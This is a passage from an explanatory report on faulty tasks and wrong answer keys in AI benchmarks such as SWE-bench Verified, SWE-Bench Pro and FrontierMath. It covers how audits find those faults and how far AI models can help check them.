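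The two scores also imply that GPT-4o solved about 8% of the removed tasks (0.317 × 33.2 + 0.683 × 8 ≈ 16), so some of them were solvable as written. OpenAI said the filter was probably "overzealous" but accepted losing some usable tasks to have more confidence in the ones that stayed.

### Narrow tests and wide tests

The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to early 2026, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were responsible for the remaining failures. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they reported. They found material faults in 59.4% of the audited tasks.

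That is 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark. If the engineers were right, the true share is at least that high, because the audit didn't cover the other 362 tasks.

In 49 of the 82 tasks, OpenAI found *narrow* tests, which enforce details of how the fix is written. In one task, the model must make Pylint, a tool for checking Python code, use type hints when it draws diagrams of a program. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the original programmer chose and that doesn't appear in the task description. A correct solution that uses any other name for the function fails with an import error.

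Another 26 tasks had *wide* tests, which check for things the issue doesn't mention. In SymPy, a mathematics library, a programmer fixed three separate problems in one function with a single change. The task describes only the third problem, but the tests cover all three, so models often fixed that one and failed the tests for the other two. The remaining seven tasks had other faults.

OpenAI's second reason for dropping the benchmark was that every leading model it tested had trained on at least some of the tasks and their fixes, because the projects are public. This worsens the effect of the faulty tests, since a model that remembers the original fix can use the name `get_annotation`, which a model that only solves the problem has to guess. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On such tasks, scores reflect memory more than skill, as in the earlier example of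 Model B, which ranked first because it matched faulty answer keys.

### Why faulty tasks pile up among the failures

Suppose that 25 of a benchmark's 500 tasks are unsolvable as written. A model that solves 60% of the 475 sound tasks fails the other 190, plus the 25 faulty ones, so faulty tasks make up 12% of its failures. A model that solves 95% of the sound tasks fails only about 24 of them, and the same 25 faulty tasks now make up 51% of its failures. In general, with a defect rate r and a model that solves a share a of the sound tasks, the faulty share of its failures is

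r / (r + (1 − r)(1 − a))

| Sound tasks solved | Sound tasks failed | Faulty tasks failed | Faulty share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 380 | 25 | 6% |
| 60% | 190 | 25 | 12% |
| 80% | 95 | 25 | 21% |
| 95% | about 24 | 25 | 51% |
| 99% | about 5 | 25 | 84% |

Every row describes the same benchmark. When models solved a fifth of the tasks, a 5% defect rate hardly mattered, and someone reviewing their failures would have found a faulty task in only about one of every 16. When models score near the top of the scale, most of their remaining failures are on faulty tasks.

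Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, found that SWE-bench Verified tasks whose tests may reject correct fixes are concentrated among the tasks that AI systems fail. They had two AI models read the issue and tests for each task, and flagged the task if both models concluded that a reasonable, correct fix could fail the tests. This flagged 117 of the 500 tasks, including 85% of those that none of the top 30 leaderboard entries had solved and 5% of those that at least 90% of the entries had solved. On average, the entries solved 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others, so the flagged tasks account for nearly two thirds of the failures.

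Difficulty alone doesn't seem to explain why the entries did worse on the tasks the AI judges flagged. The judges did flag harder tasks more often, picking out 13% of those that OpenAI's developers had expected to take less than 15 minutes and 58% of those expected to take over an hour. But among tasks with similar estimated times, the entries still did more than 50 points worse on the flagged ones. Aggarwal and Hu also had a model loosen the flagged tests and reran 2,186 fixes that had failed, and 61% passed. Some of those fixes may be wrong, since a looser test lets more through. When the model had to loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed fixes passed.

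Another Pylint issue is a request for the tool to follow a standard for where programs keep their data, and it specifies the folder `~/.local/share`. The test requires the folder for temporary cached files instead. None of the top 30 entries passed the test, but all 30 passed a looser version that also accepts the folder named in the issue.

### Epoch AI's lower estimate

Eight months before OpenAI's audit, the research group Epoch AI published a much more favorable assessment. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) were confident that the error rate was "relatively low", between 5% and 10%. Their reasons were that the projects' maintainers had accepted every original fix and that three people had reviewed every task.

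Brand and Denain themselves also inspected 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the top five leaderboard entries at the time had solved, and judged 14 of the 40 (35%) invalid. If that rate held for all 85 tasks, about 6% of the benchmark would be invalid. If it also held for the tasks that only one or two of the five entries had solved, the figure would be 10%.

| Estimate | Tasks inspected | Judged faulty | Share of the benchmark |
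|---|---|---|---|
| Brand and Denain, June 2025 | 40 of the 85 that none of five entries solved | 14 (35%) | 5–10%, by extrapolation |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | 138 that o3 didn't solve consistently | 82 (59%) | At least 16% |
| Aggarwal and Hu, November 2026 | All 500, by AI judges | 117 (23%) | 23%, counting only tests that are too strict |

OpenAI's figure is higher partly because it inspected more tasks. Its engineers also found faults in a larger share of them, 59% compared with 35%, and that gap is too wide to be due to chance. Enrichment should have produced the opposite result, because tasks that nobody solves should contain more faults than tasks that one model solves only some of the time. The most likely explanation is that six engineers per task noticed more faults than two researchers did, or that the engineers had a lower threshold for calling something a fault. However, Brand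 and Denain report being deliberately strict. They counted one task as invalid because its issue mentions only negative hours while its tests also use negative minutes.

A task-by-task comparison could settle this, but OpenAI published no per-task labels for its 2026 audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, as Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*. It had released every label in 2024. Without the 2026 labels, outsiders can't check the auditors' judgments or rescore models with the faulty tasks removed.

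Aggarwal and Hu's estimate has a different basis. Their judges flagged 4% of the tasks that earlier evidence suggested were fine and missed 11% of those that human auditors had found too strict. At these rates the two kinds of error roughly cancel out, so 23% is a fair estimate of what they set out to measure. But their standard is demanding, because they flag a task if just one check rejects one reasonable fix, even one that most programmers would never write. In 2024, some of these tasks would have received a rating of 1, which was acceptable.

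Epoch AI has since changed its position, at least partly. Its page for *SWE-bench Verified* evaluations now labels the benchmark "Flawed", although it still quotes the estimate of 5–10%. Epoch AI also leaves out 16 tasks that don't run reliably on its systems, for example because their tests need a network connection. A reviewer who read those tasks without running them could easily have passed them.

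### SWE-Bench Pro

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of 1,865 tasks, 731 of them public, designed to prevent both narrow and wide tests. People rewrote each problem statement and added a list of requirements based on the tests. Where the tests expected particular function or class names, the task states them, which would have fixed the `get_annotation` problem. People also checked the tests and removed any that were irrelevant to the description or too broad.

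The day after OpenAI recommended the benchmark, a post titled *swe bench pro is even worse* reported an audit of 100 random tasks, done with help from Anthropic's model Claude. Many tests barely checked the intended feature. Many lists of requirements included details that the tests never used, which needlessly gave away part of the solution. One test, from a program called flipt that switches software features on and off, required a wrong answer. It checks whether 3 "is not one of" 5, 3.14159 and 4. The correct result is true, but the test passes only if the result is false, because the original programmer made a mistake that the project corrected only later.

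In July 2026, OpenAI published its own audit of the 731 public tasks, on which the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated each flagged task in its working environment, and a researcher made the final decision, identifying 200 tasks as broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and identified 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

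The engineers reviewed only the flagged tasks and found 87% of them broken. Nobody in this campaign reviewed the other 445, so the overall rate of 34.1% leaves out any faults the filter missed. The rate could also be too high if the engineers knew that every task they reviewed had been flagged, although they had to form their own view before seeing the filter's analysis. Including some unflagged tasks in the review would have tested for both problems.

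A model can pass a task that this audit counts as broken. A model that scores 80.3% fails 144 tasks, so it must have passed at least 105 of the 249 broken ones, even if every task it failed was broken. Some passed because the tests were too lenient, which was the engineers' most common complaint for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks. Lenient tests raise scores, and an audit that looks only at failures, like the one of SWE-bench Verified, would miss them.

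Scale AI, which created the benchmark, then repaired it with another company, Reflection AI. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that they reviewed all 731 tasks, removed 89 and repaired 391. These 480 tasks make up 66% of the benchmark, but that figure overstates how many had bad instructions or tests, because 223 of the repairs changed only the files that control grading. Excluding faults in the grading setup or computing environment and miscellaneous edits, 212 tasks (29%) had a problem with the instructions or tests. This is close to OpenAI's estimate, though the definitions differ.

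The best system now solves all but four of the 642 tasks in the repaired version (99.4%). Newer models account for some of the improvement, but the repairs clearly helped. Of 27 tasks with repaired instructions, 18 were unsolved by every system the team tried on the old version, and all the leading systems now solve 15.

### Why the reviewers missed them

Enrichment explains why the faults became so important, but not how they got into the benchmark. Three developers had approved each of the 82 faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified, although any one of them could have removed the task.

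**Inconsistent judgments.** The developers often disagreed about the same task. Repeating the earlier calculation with the actual figures for the tests (an alpha of 0.41 and 61.1% of tasks flagged) implies that a second panel of three would have flagged about 29% of the tasks that the first panel passed. Some of those flags would have been mistakes, but the number was still a good reason in 2024 to expect that a later audit would find more faults.

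**Unfamiliar code.** Lack of expertise may explain some errors, but it is unlikely to be the main cause. OpenAI's developers were not necessarily experts in the projects they reviewed, though they had time to get to know them. A newcomer can't easily tell whether a test requires something that everyone on the project does or something that the original programmer happened to choose. The researchers who tried OpenAI's method themselves agreed least about the project they knew least well. However, many of the faults can be found with little knowledge of the code. For example, anyone who compares the tests with the issue can see that `get_annotation` appears only in the tests. Aggarwal and Hu's AI judges had no access to the projects' code beyond what appeared in the tests, and still identified 89% of the known cases.

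OpenAI asked its developers to rate tasks, not to solve them. A reviewer who only reads a task has to imagine a correct fix that differs from the original to notice that a test is too narrow. Someone who has just read the original fix may not think of one, although Aggarwal and Hu found that showing the original fix to their AI judges made little difference.

The fault becomes obvious when a working alternative fix fails the tests. For *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, an AI agent compared the written instructions with the tests and the original fix, and a person reviewed its findings. This flagged 161 tasks. Dan and colleagues also ran two strong models on every task, each in two setups, and had another model work out why attempts failed. That flagged 54 tasks, including 39 that the first check had missed. In one task, the program had to list the apps installed on a Mac. The instructions said to use the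 name of an app's folder if the app's own name was unreadable. Two of the four setups did this and reported `Sample.app`, but the test expected `Sample`. Running solutions can't replace reading, though, because it missed 146 of the tasks that reading flagged.

This method would have found far fewer errors in 2024, because the best models failed most tasks through their own mistakes and so produced few correct fixes for a faulty test to reject. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, saw the same pattern in CORE-Bench Hard, a set of 45 tasks in which an agent reruns the code behind a scientific paper. They read records of what the agents did and found 15 tasks with errors, including wrong reference answers and unsolvable tasks. Earlier agents hadn't got far enough to run into these problems.

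Some auditors no longer rely on reading alone. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) audits SWE-Gym, a collection of similar tasks for training coding agents, and counts a test as too strict only if the test has rejected a specific alternative fix. This standard reduces false alarms, but it can miss a fault when nobody comes up with the right alternative.

*Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) describes two mistakes that recur in human labels of coding tasks. Reviewers approve an issue as clear when the key information is behind a link, which a person can open but a model without internet access cannot. They also approve tests that require an exact error message the issue never gives. A written checklist could catch both mistakes by having reviewers check for links in the issue and exact error messages in the tests.

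These causes overlap, and no one has run an experiment to separate them, such as giving the same tasks to experts and newcomers, with and without having them write a fix. The evidence is strongest for inconsistent judgments and for reviewers not solving the tasks themselves. Blind solving addresses both, and Dan and colleagues used it to check the instructions that their engineers had corrected. An engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the original fix had to write a solution from the corrected instructions, and the team kept the correction only if that solution passed the hidden tests. Passing shows that the instructions are sufficient for one competent person, though a second person might still make a reasonable choice that the tests reject.

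Screening can still help. Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, searched coding benchmarks for tests that depend on names, file paths or exact text that the task doesn't provide. In benchmarks that use release notes or AI-written summaries as instructions, at least a third of the tasks had this problem. Almost none did in benchmarks whose developers had screened the tasks or written them to fit their tests. Ding's program looks only for these missing details, so it wouldn't detect a test that checks too little, or one that wrongly expects 3 to be among 5, 3.14159 and 4.

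## How much of the checking can AI models do?

AI models can now do much of the work of finding faulty items. OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro used AI agents to investigate suspicious tasks, and HLE-Verified used models' repeated attempts to help decide which items to recheck. A model can read thousands of items in a day, and on a hard technical question it may be more likely to be right than the person who wrote the reference answer. But benchmarks exist to test models, so letting models decide what counts as correct is risky.

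### When models agree with each other and not with the key

The simplest method is to have several strong models answer every question, then check the questions where they agree on an answer that differs from the key. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, rechecked every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly. It found two wrong keys among the 25 multiple-choice questions in a high-school exam. The other questions with very low scores were hard, needed an image, or referred to another question.

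Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder did this on a larger scale in a preprint from December 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), they gave 5,406 MMLU questions to 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all 12 models chose the same option, which differed from the key. The researchers could settle 63 of these, and the key was wrong on all 63. The models' answer was right on 61. Of the remaining two questions, one had no fully correct option, and on the other, experts chose neither the models' answer nor the key's.

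One of the questions is about how importing an entertainment system from China affects US net exports and GDP. According to the answer key, both fall. The models all answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same. This is correct, because the purchase adds as much to consumption as it subtracts from net exports.

MMLU-Redux had already corrected 34 of the 63 wrong keys, so the models' agreement revealed 29 new ones. Even if the six unresolved keys are all correct, 91% of the flagged keys were wrong. But the method missed 51 (60%) of the 85 keys that MMLU-Redux had corrected in this set. On those questions, either at least one of the 12 models chose the wrong keyed answer or the models disagreed among themselves. Flagging a question when ten of the 12 models agree would catch more wrong keys but also produce more false alarms.

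False alarms are a bigger problem on harder tests, where models often make the same mistake. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) looked at medical questions on which eight AI-generated answers all agreed. According to the answer key, the unanimous answer was wrong on 13.4% of these questions in MedQA and 79% in MedXpertQA, a much harder test. The questions with unanimous wrong answers made up 23% of MedXpertQA. If they were all flagged for checking, most of the flags would be false alarms unless more than about 11% of the test's keys are wrong.

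Models that interpret images share errors too. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) found 134 questions among MMStar's 1,500 (8.9%) on which every model that gave a usable answer chose the same option, but the answer key listed a different one. The paper calls these only "candidates" for wrong keys, because when two of its models were both marked wrong, they had picked the same option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with 26% to 27% by chance. Some of that agreement may come from wrong keys, though, since two models that give the same correct answer are both marked wrong if the key is wrong.

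Questions can also have faults other than a wrong answer. The AI auditor in *From Small to Large* upheld complaints about 65 of the 107 medical questions that all 12 tested models had missed. It classed 46 of the 65 as ambiguous or as having another equally defensible answer, 18 as having a wrong answer key, and one as having an outdated key.

### Odd patterns of right and wrong answers

Models' results can expose a faulty question even when the models don't agree on an answer. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) looked for questions that good models tend to fail and weaker models tend to pass. The table shows an invented example with six models.

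| Model | Total score out of 20 | Ordinary question | Suspicious question |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | Right | Wrong |
| B | 16 | Right | Wrong |
| C | 14 | Right | Right |
| D | 10 | Right | Wrong |
| E | 8 | Wrong | Right |
| F | 6 | Wrong | Right |

Truong and colleagues use three statistics:

- **Item-total correlation** compares the results on one question with the models' total scores. It is 0.82 for the ordinary question and −0.62 for the suspicious one.
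- **Tetrachoric correlation** compares two questions. If a models get both right, b get only the first, c get only the second and d get neither, the correlation has the same sign as ad − bc. For the two questions in the table, that is 1 × 0 − 3 × 2 = −6. The method assumes that a normally distributed ability lies behind each question, estimates how closely the two abilities go together, and averages the result over all pairs that include the question.
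- **Item scalability** adds up a question's covariances with all the other questions and divides the sum by the amount of variation expected from chance.

People who report a single score for a model assume it summarizes the model's ability. If it does, better models should be more likely to get each question right. Truong and colleagues prove that none of the three statistics should then be negative, except by chance. A negative value is therefore a reason to inspect the question.

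One GSM8K question asks for the total price of 20 popsicles at $0.25 each and four ice cream bars at $0.50 each. The grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00", so models lost credit for writing the price in the same format as the question.

The team collected results from 40 to 91 models on each of nine benchmarks and gave reviewers the 50 questions from each benchmark with the most suspicious tetrachoric correlations. On the benchmark where this worked best, 84% of the 50 questions had a fault. In a Thai exam, a native speaker found a faulty question that asked how many nouns were in a passage. The answer is seven, but that option was missing, probably because text-recognition software had misread the Thai numeral for seven as the similar-looking numeral for three.

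The 84% is the highest of nine results and is hard to interpret without knowing how common faults are in the whole benchmark. The team found faults in about 30 of the first 100 GSM8K questions, nearly always in the grader. A random selection of 50 would therefore have included about 15 faulty questions.

The team also had OpenAI's o1 model review those 100 questions, along with the answer keys and several models' responses. The team reports a precision of 98%, which would mean that 98% of the questions o1 flagged were faulty. That isn't possible with only about 30 faulty questions, so the figure probably means that o1 classified 98 of the 100 correctly. This is a very good result for grader faults, which take people a long time to find.

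Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organizations, since similar models add little information. Even then, the statistics can't detect a fault in a question that every model fails, because a correlation needs some variation. Checking whether models agree on an answer that differs from the key can find such a fault. Neither method will find a wrong key that the strong models match, because the question then looks normal. The statistics can also flag a sound question if it tests a skill unrelated to the rest of the benchmark.

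### Letting a model challenge the key

A flag only shows a reviewer where to look, but researchers can also ask the model for evidence of an error. The benchmark in *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) contains sentences from AI-written research reports, each labelled for whether the scientific literature supports it. A model that disagrees with a label has to submit a different one with evidence. An expert compares this submission with the existing label and its recorded reasons, and changes the label if the model's case is stronger. The team scores the model only after these changes.

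To measure the experts' accuracy, the team hid 143 sentences with known labels among the 621 in the test set. It had introduced an error into 120 of the 143. PhD-level specialists working alone on reports in their own fields labeled 60.8% of the hidden sentences correctly. After three rounds of judging challenges from increasingly capable AI agents, they reached 90.9%.

The table shows how experts responded to an agent's verdict and evidence, apparently in the first of those rounds.

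| Expert's original label | Agent's label | Share of sentences | Expert's final label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 44.8% | Always right |
| Right | Wrong | 16.1% | Right for 13.3%, wrong for 2.8% |
| Wrong | Right | 28.0% | Right for 22.4%, wrong for 5.6% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 11.2% | Always wrong |

When the agent was wrong and the expert had been right, the expert kept the right label about five times out of six. This suggests the experts weighed the evidence. But when both were wrong, the expert never found the mistake.

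Better judgment may not explain all of the improvement. Nobody tested how much the experts would have improved just by taking another look. Also, most of the hidden sentences were false, so a person who rejected all of them would have scored about 84%, if the scoring counts every kind of rejection alike. Experts who became more suspicious after seeing the agents' objections would have improved even without judging the evidence well.

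The three rounds of challenges together took only 34.5% of the experts' time, and the original labeling took the rest. The number of sentences that needed expert work fell from 621 at the start to 182 in the last round.

Experts in theoretical physics have also had to correct their own answers. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. The team at first thought OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had made errors on several of them, but consulting the experts revealed subtle mistakes in their original solutions. Astra's answers matched the corrected solutions each time, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

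An automated analysis of the answers also found two problems that didn't fully specify a convention, and the answer key now allows for the conventions the models used. The answers are numbers that are hard to guess, so a model and an expert are unlikely to reach the same wrong number by coincidence. But some experts used AI tools to solve their problems, which makes a shared mistake more likely.

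### The FrontierMath audit

FrontierMath is a set of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems that Epoch AI developed with funding from OpenAI. In their announcement of the benchmark, *FrontierMath*, Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) report that more than 60 mathematicians collaborated on it. Expert reviewers checked that each problem was correct and unambiguous and that nobody could easily guess the answer. Second reviews of a random sample then found errors in about one problem in 20.

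Early evidence suggested that reviewers could miss serious faults. An outside reader found that the first public sample problem contained a formula that made no sense. The problem's author confirmed this in a comment on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed that most of the flags were valid and began a full human review. A month later, it released a second version and listed the changes on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* page.

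| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in the first version | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Problems in the second version | 295 | 43 | 338 |
| Share corrected or removed | 43% | 38% | 42% |

The correction raised scores substantially. Before it, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on Tiers 1–3 and 38% on Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. On the second version, it scored 82.5% and 58.5%, according to The Aggregate Digest (2026), a newsletter that tracks benchmark results. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board but the rankings stayed similar. Claude Fable 5 came first, with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4.

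The old and new scores are consistent with each other. If 43% of the problems in Tiers 1–3 were faulty, a model that solved 82.5% of the sound ones and matched the answer key on 6% of the faulty ones would have scored 50%. The answers are hard to guess, so models would rarely match a wrong answer in the key. The faults would therefore lower every model's score by about the same proportion, which would explain why the rankings hardly changed.

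The low number of errors found by the second reviews in 2024 is much harder to explain. If 42% of the problems had been faulty then, even a sample of 20 would have had only about a 1 in 3,500 chance of containing no more than one faulty problem. Epoch AI has added problems since, and the later ones may have had more errors. The reviewers in 2024 may also have used a narrower definition of an error, although Epoch AI describes the errors it fixed in 2026 as "small but critical". The most likely explanation is that the reviewers missed most of the errors.

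### What a sample audit can rule out

Checking a random sample is the usual way to estimate a defect rate without rechecking everything. If a share r of a large benchmark's items are faulty, the chance that a random sample of n items contains no faults is

(1 − r)ⁿ

If 3% of items are defective, the chance of finding no defects in a sample of 100 is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 4.8%. So if reviewers check 100 items and find nothing wrong, they can be 95% confident that the defect rate is below about 3%. For a sample of n items, the limit is approximately 3/n. *UniCode* (2025), which describes a coding benchmark, recommends this kind of spot check to put an upper limit on how far faulty items could have shifted a reported score.

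The table shows the highest defect rate that is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a sample in which reviewers found no defects. The calculation assumes that reviewers recognize every defect. If they notice only half, the limit doubles.

| Sample size | Reviewers notice every fault | They notice half | They notice one in eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 19% | 76% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 10% | 39% |
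| 100 | 3.0% | 6% | 24% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 2% | 8% |

If FrontierMath's early reviewers found errors in 5% of the problems when 42% were faulty, they caught roughly one in eight of the faulty problems. *LongSocialBench*'s final check of 100 items found no wrong answers, but this limits the rate of wrong answers to 3% only if the checkers would have recognized one in such long discussions.

Developers can estimate how many faults reviewers notice by planting some, as Huang and colleagues did, though planted faults may be easier to spot than real ones. They can also estimate how many faults a sample contains by having people and a model check it separately. Suppose the people find ten faults, the model finds 30, and six faults are on both lists. The people caught six of the model's 30, or 20%, which suggests that their ten are about 20% of all the faults and that the sample contains about 50.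 This estimate is too low if people and models tend to miss the same faults.

### Do keys drift toward what models believe?

If models decide which items are sound, the benchmark could end up rewarding agreement with models. Tang and Qu tested this with grammar benchmarks in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026). Each item pairs a sentence meant to be acceptable with one meant to be unacceptable, and a language model gets credit if it gives the acceptable sentence a higher probability. They had about 20 human judgments for each of 348 English pairs and 12 for each of 1,693 Quebec French pairs, so they could compare AI validators with people.

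When three AI models chose the better sentence in each English pair, they agreed with the human majority on 94% to 95% of the pairs, slightly more often than a panel of five people did. But they caught only 9% to 20% of the pairs whose label people had rejected, while a single person caught 47%. For example, the benchmark's label makes "James is pleasant to flee from" acceptable and "James is apt to flee from" unacceptable. Only half of the human judges agreed, but none of the AI validators objected. They nearly always sided with the benchmark's label, which gives high agreement when most labels are right. (There were only 19 such pairs in English, so the percentages are rough.)

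Tang and Qu then removed every pair that one of the AI validators had flagged when it rated the sentences separately. This raised the average score of ten smaller models by 5.6 points across the two languages but barely changed their rankings. Removing the same number of random pairs did not change the average. Among pairs whose labels people supported, the models scored 18.9 points lower on the flagged pairs than on the others. The filter therefore removed many valid questions that the models got wrong. A repeat of the experiment in Dutch, with the method fixed in advance, found a gap of 13.4 points.

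The models also scored 13.7 points lower on pairs that a single person flagged, so part of the effect comes from pairs that are difficult for people too. But the gap was larger for pairs flagged by each of the AI validators, which suggests that the validators shared some of the tested models' mistakes.

The risk of drift depends on what the answer key is meant to record. Native speakers decide which sentences sound acceptable in their language, so a model can't overrule them with a good argument. The effect of an import on GDP doesn't depend on anyone's intuition, and a mathematician can check a proposed correction to FrontierMath without trusting the model that suggested it. Labels in *DeepFact* fall in between, because experts have to weigh published evidence. Two of the three agents that challenged its labels were versions of the team's own checking program, which then scored highest on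 the benchmark. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that updates could tune the labels to an agent's habits, and they plan a new expert audit whenever updates have changed more than 5% of the verdicts.

People who see a model's answer first may simply accept it, as the experiments with suggested labels showed. The best protection is to have reviewers record their own answers before they see the model's. Huang and colleagues' experts had done this, so the team could also count how often an agent misled the experts.

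Adding more models doesn't help much if they all learned the same error. Evidence helps more. *Unanimously Wrong* asked models to reconsider their unanimous answers. Telling them to play devil's advocate reversed none of 746 answers, while giving them documents with counter-evidence reversed 14% to 26.5% of the wrong answers and only 3.3% to 5.5% of the right ones. The models still kept most of their wrong answers, so a person has to judge the evidence.

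An audit of disputed items misses wrong answer keys when the models give the same wrong answers, as does any audit that inspects only models' failures. It therefore also needs a random sample of the undisputed items. *From Small to Large* included 60 random questions on which all 12 models had matched the key, and its auditor found no faults in them. If the auditor were perfect, this result would put an upper bound of about 5% on the defect rate among such questions. But the auditor was a Claude model, which may well make the same mistakes as the tested models. People should check this sample, preferably by solving the questions without seeing the answers.

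### What is left for people to do?

Some labels are still too difficult for models to check. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 1,000 records of AI agents using tools. Each record is labeled "safe" or "unsafe", and the unsafe ones also have three detailed labels, for the source of the risk, the way the agent failed and the resulting harm. After a program and a model had filtered the records, five reviewers audited all of them. They changed only five of the "safe" or "unsafe" labels, but they corrected 165 of the detailed labels, on 129 of the unsafe records (about a quarter). A model could hardly have replaced the reviewers, since GPT-5.4 chose the final label for the source of the risk only 33.6% of the time.

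People also have to decide what a question is meant to test. A model may detect that a coding test requires a function name the instructions don't give, but the developers have to decide whether to add the name or loosen the test. For questions about grammar, humor or offensive language, the answer key is supposed to record people's judgments. Some questions also require local knowledge to check. The reviewer of the Thai exam found questions whose answers depended on cultural norms, which a foreign reviewer with a translation tool could easily have missed.

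For questions with checkable answers, people can spend less time reading every item and more time on disputes and random samples. Suppose models flag 80 items in a benchmark of 1,000. Experts answer those 80 independently before judging them, then blind-solve a random 100 of the other 920. If they find two faults in that sample, about 18 of the unflagged items are probably faulty, and as many as 57 could be, at 95% confidence. The developers can publish that range with the benchmark, or check more items if 57 would be too many.
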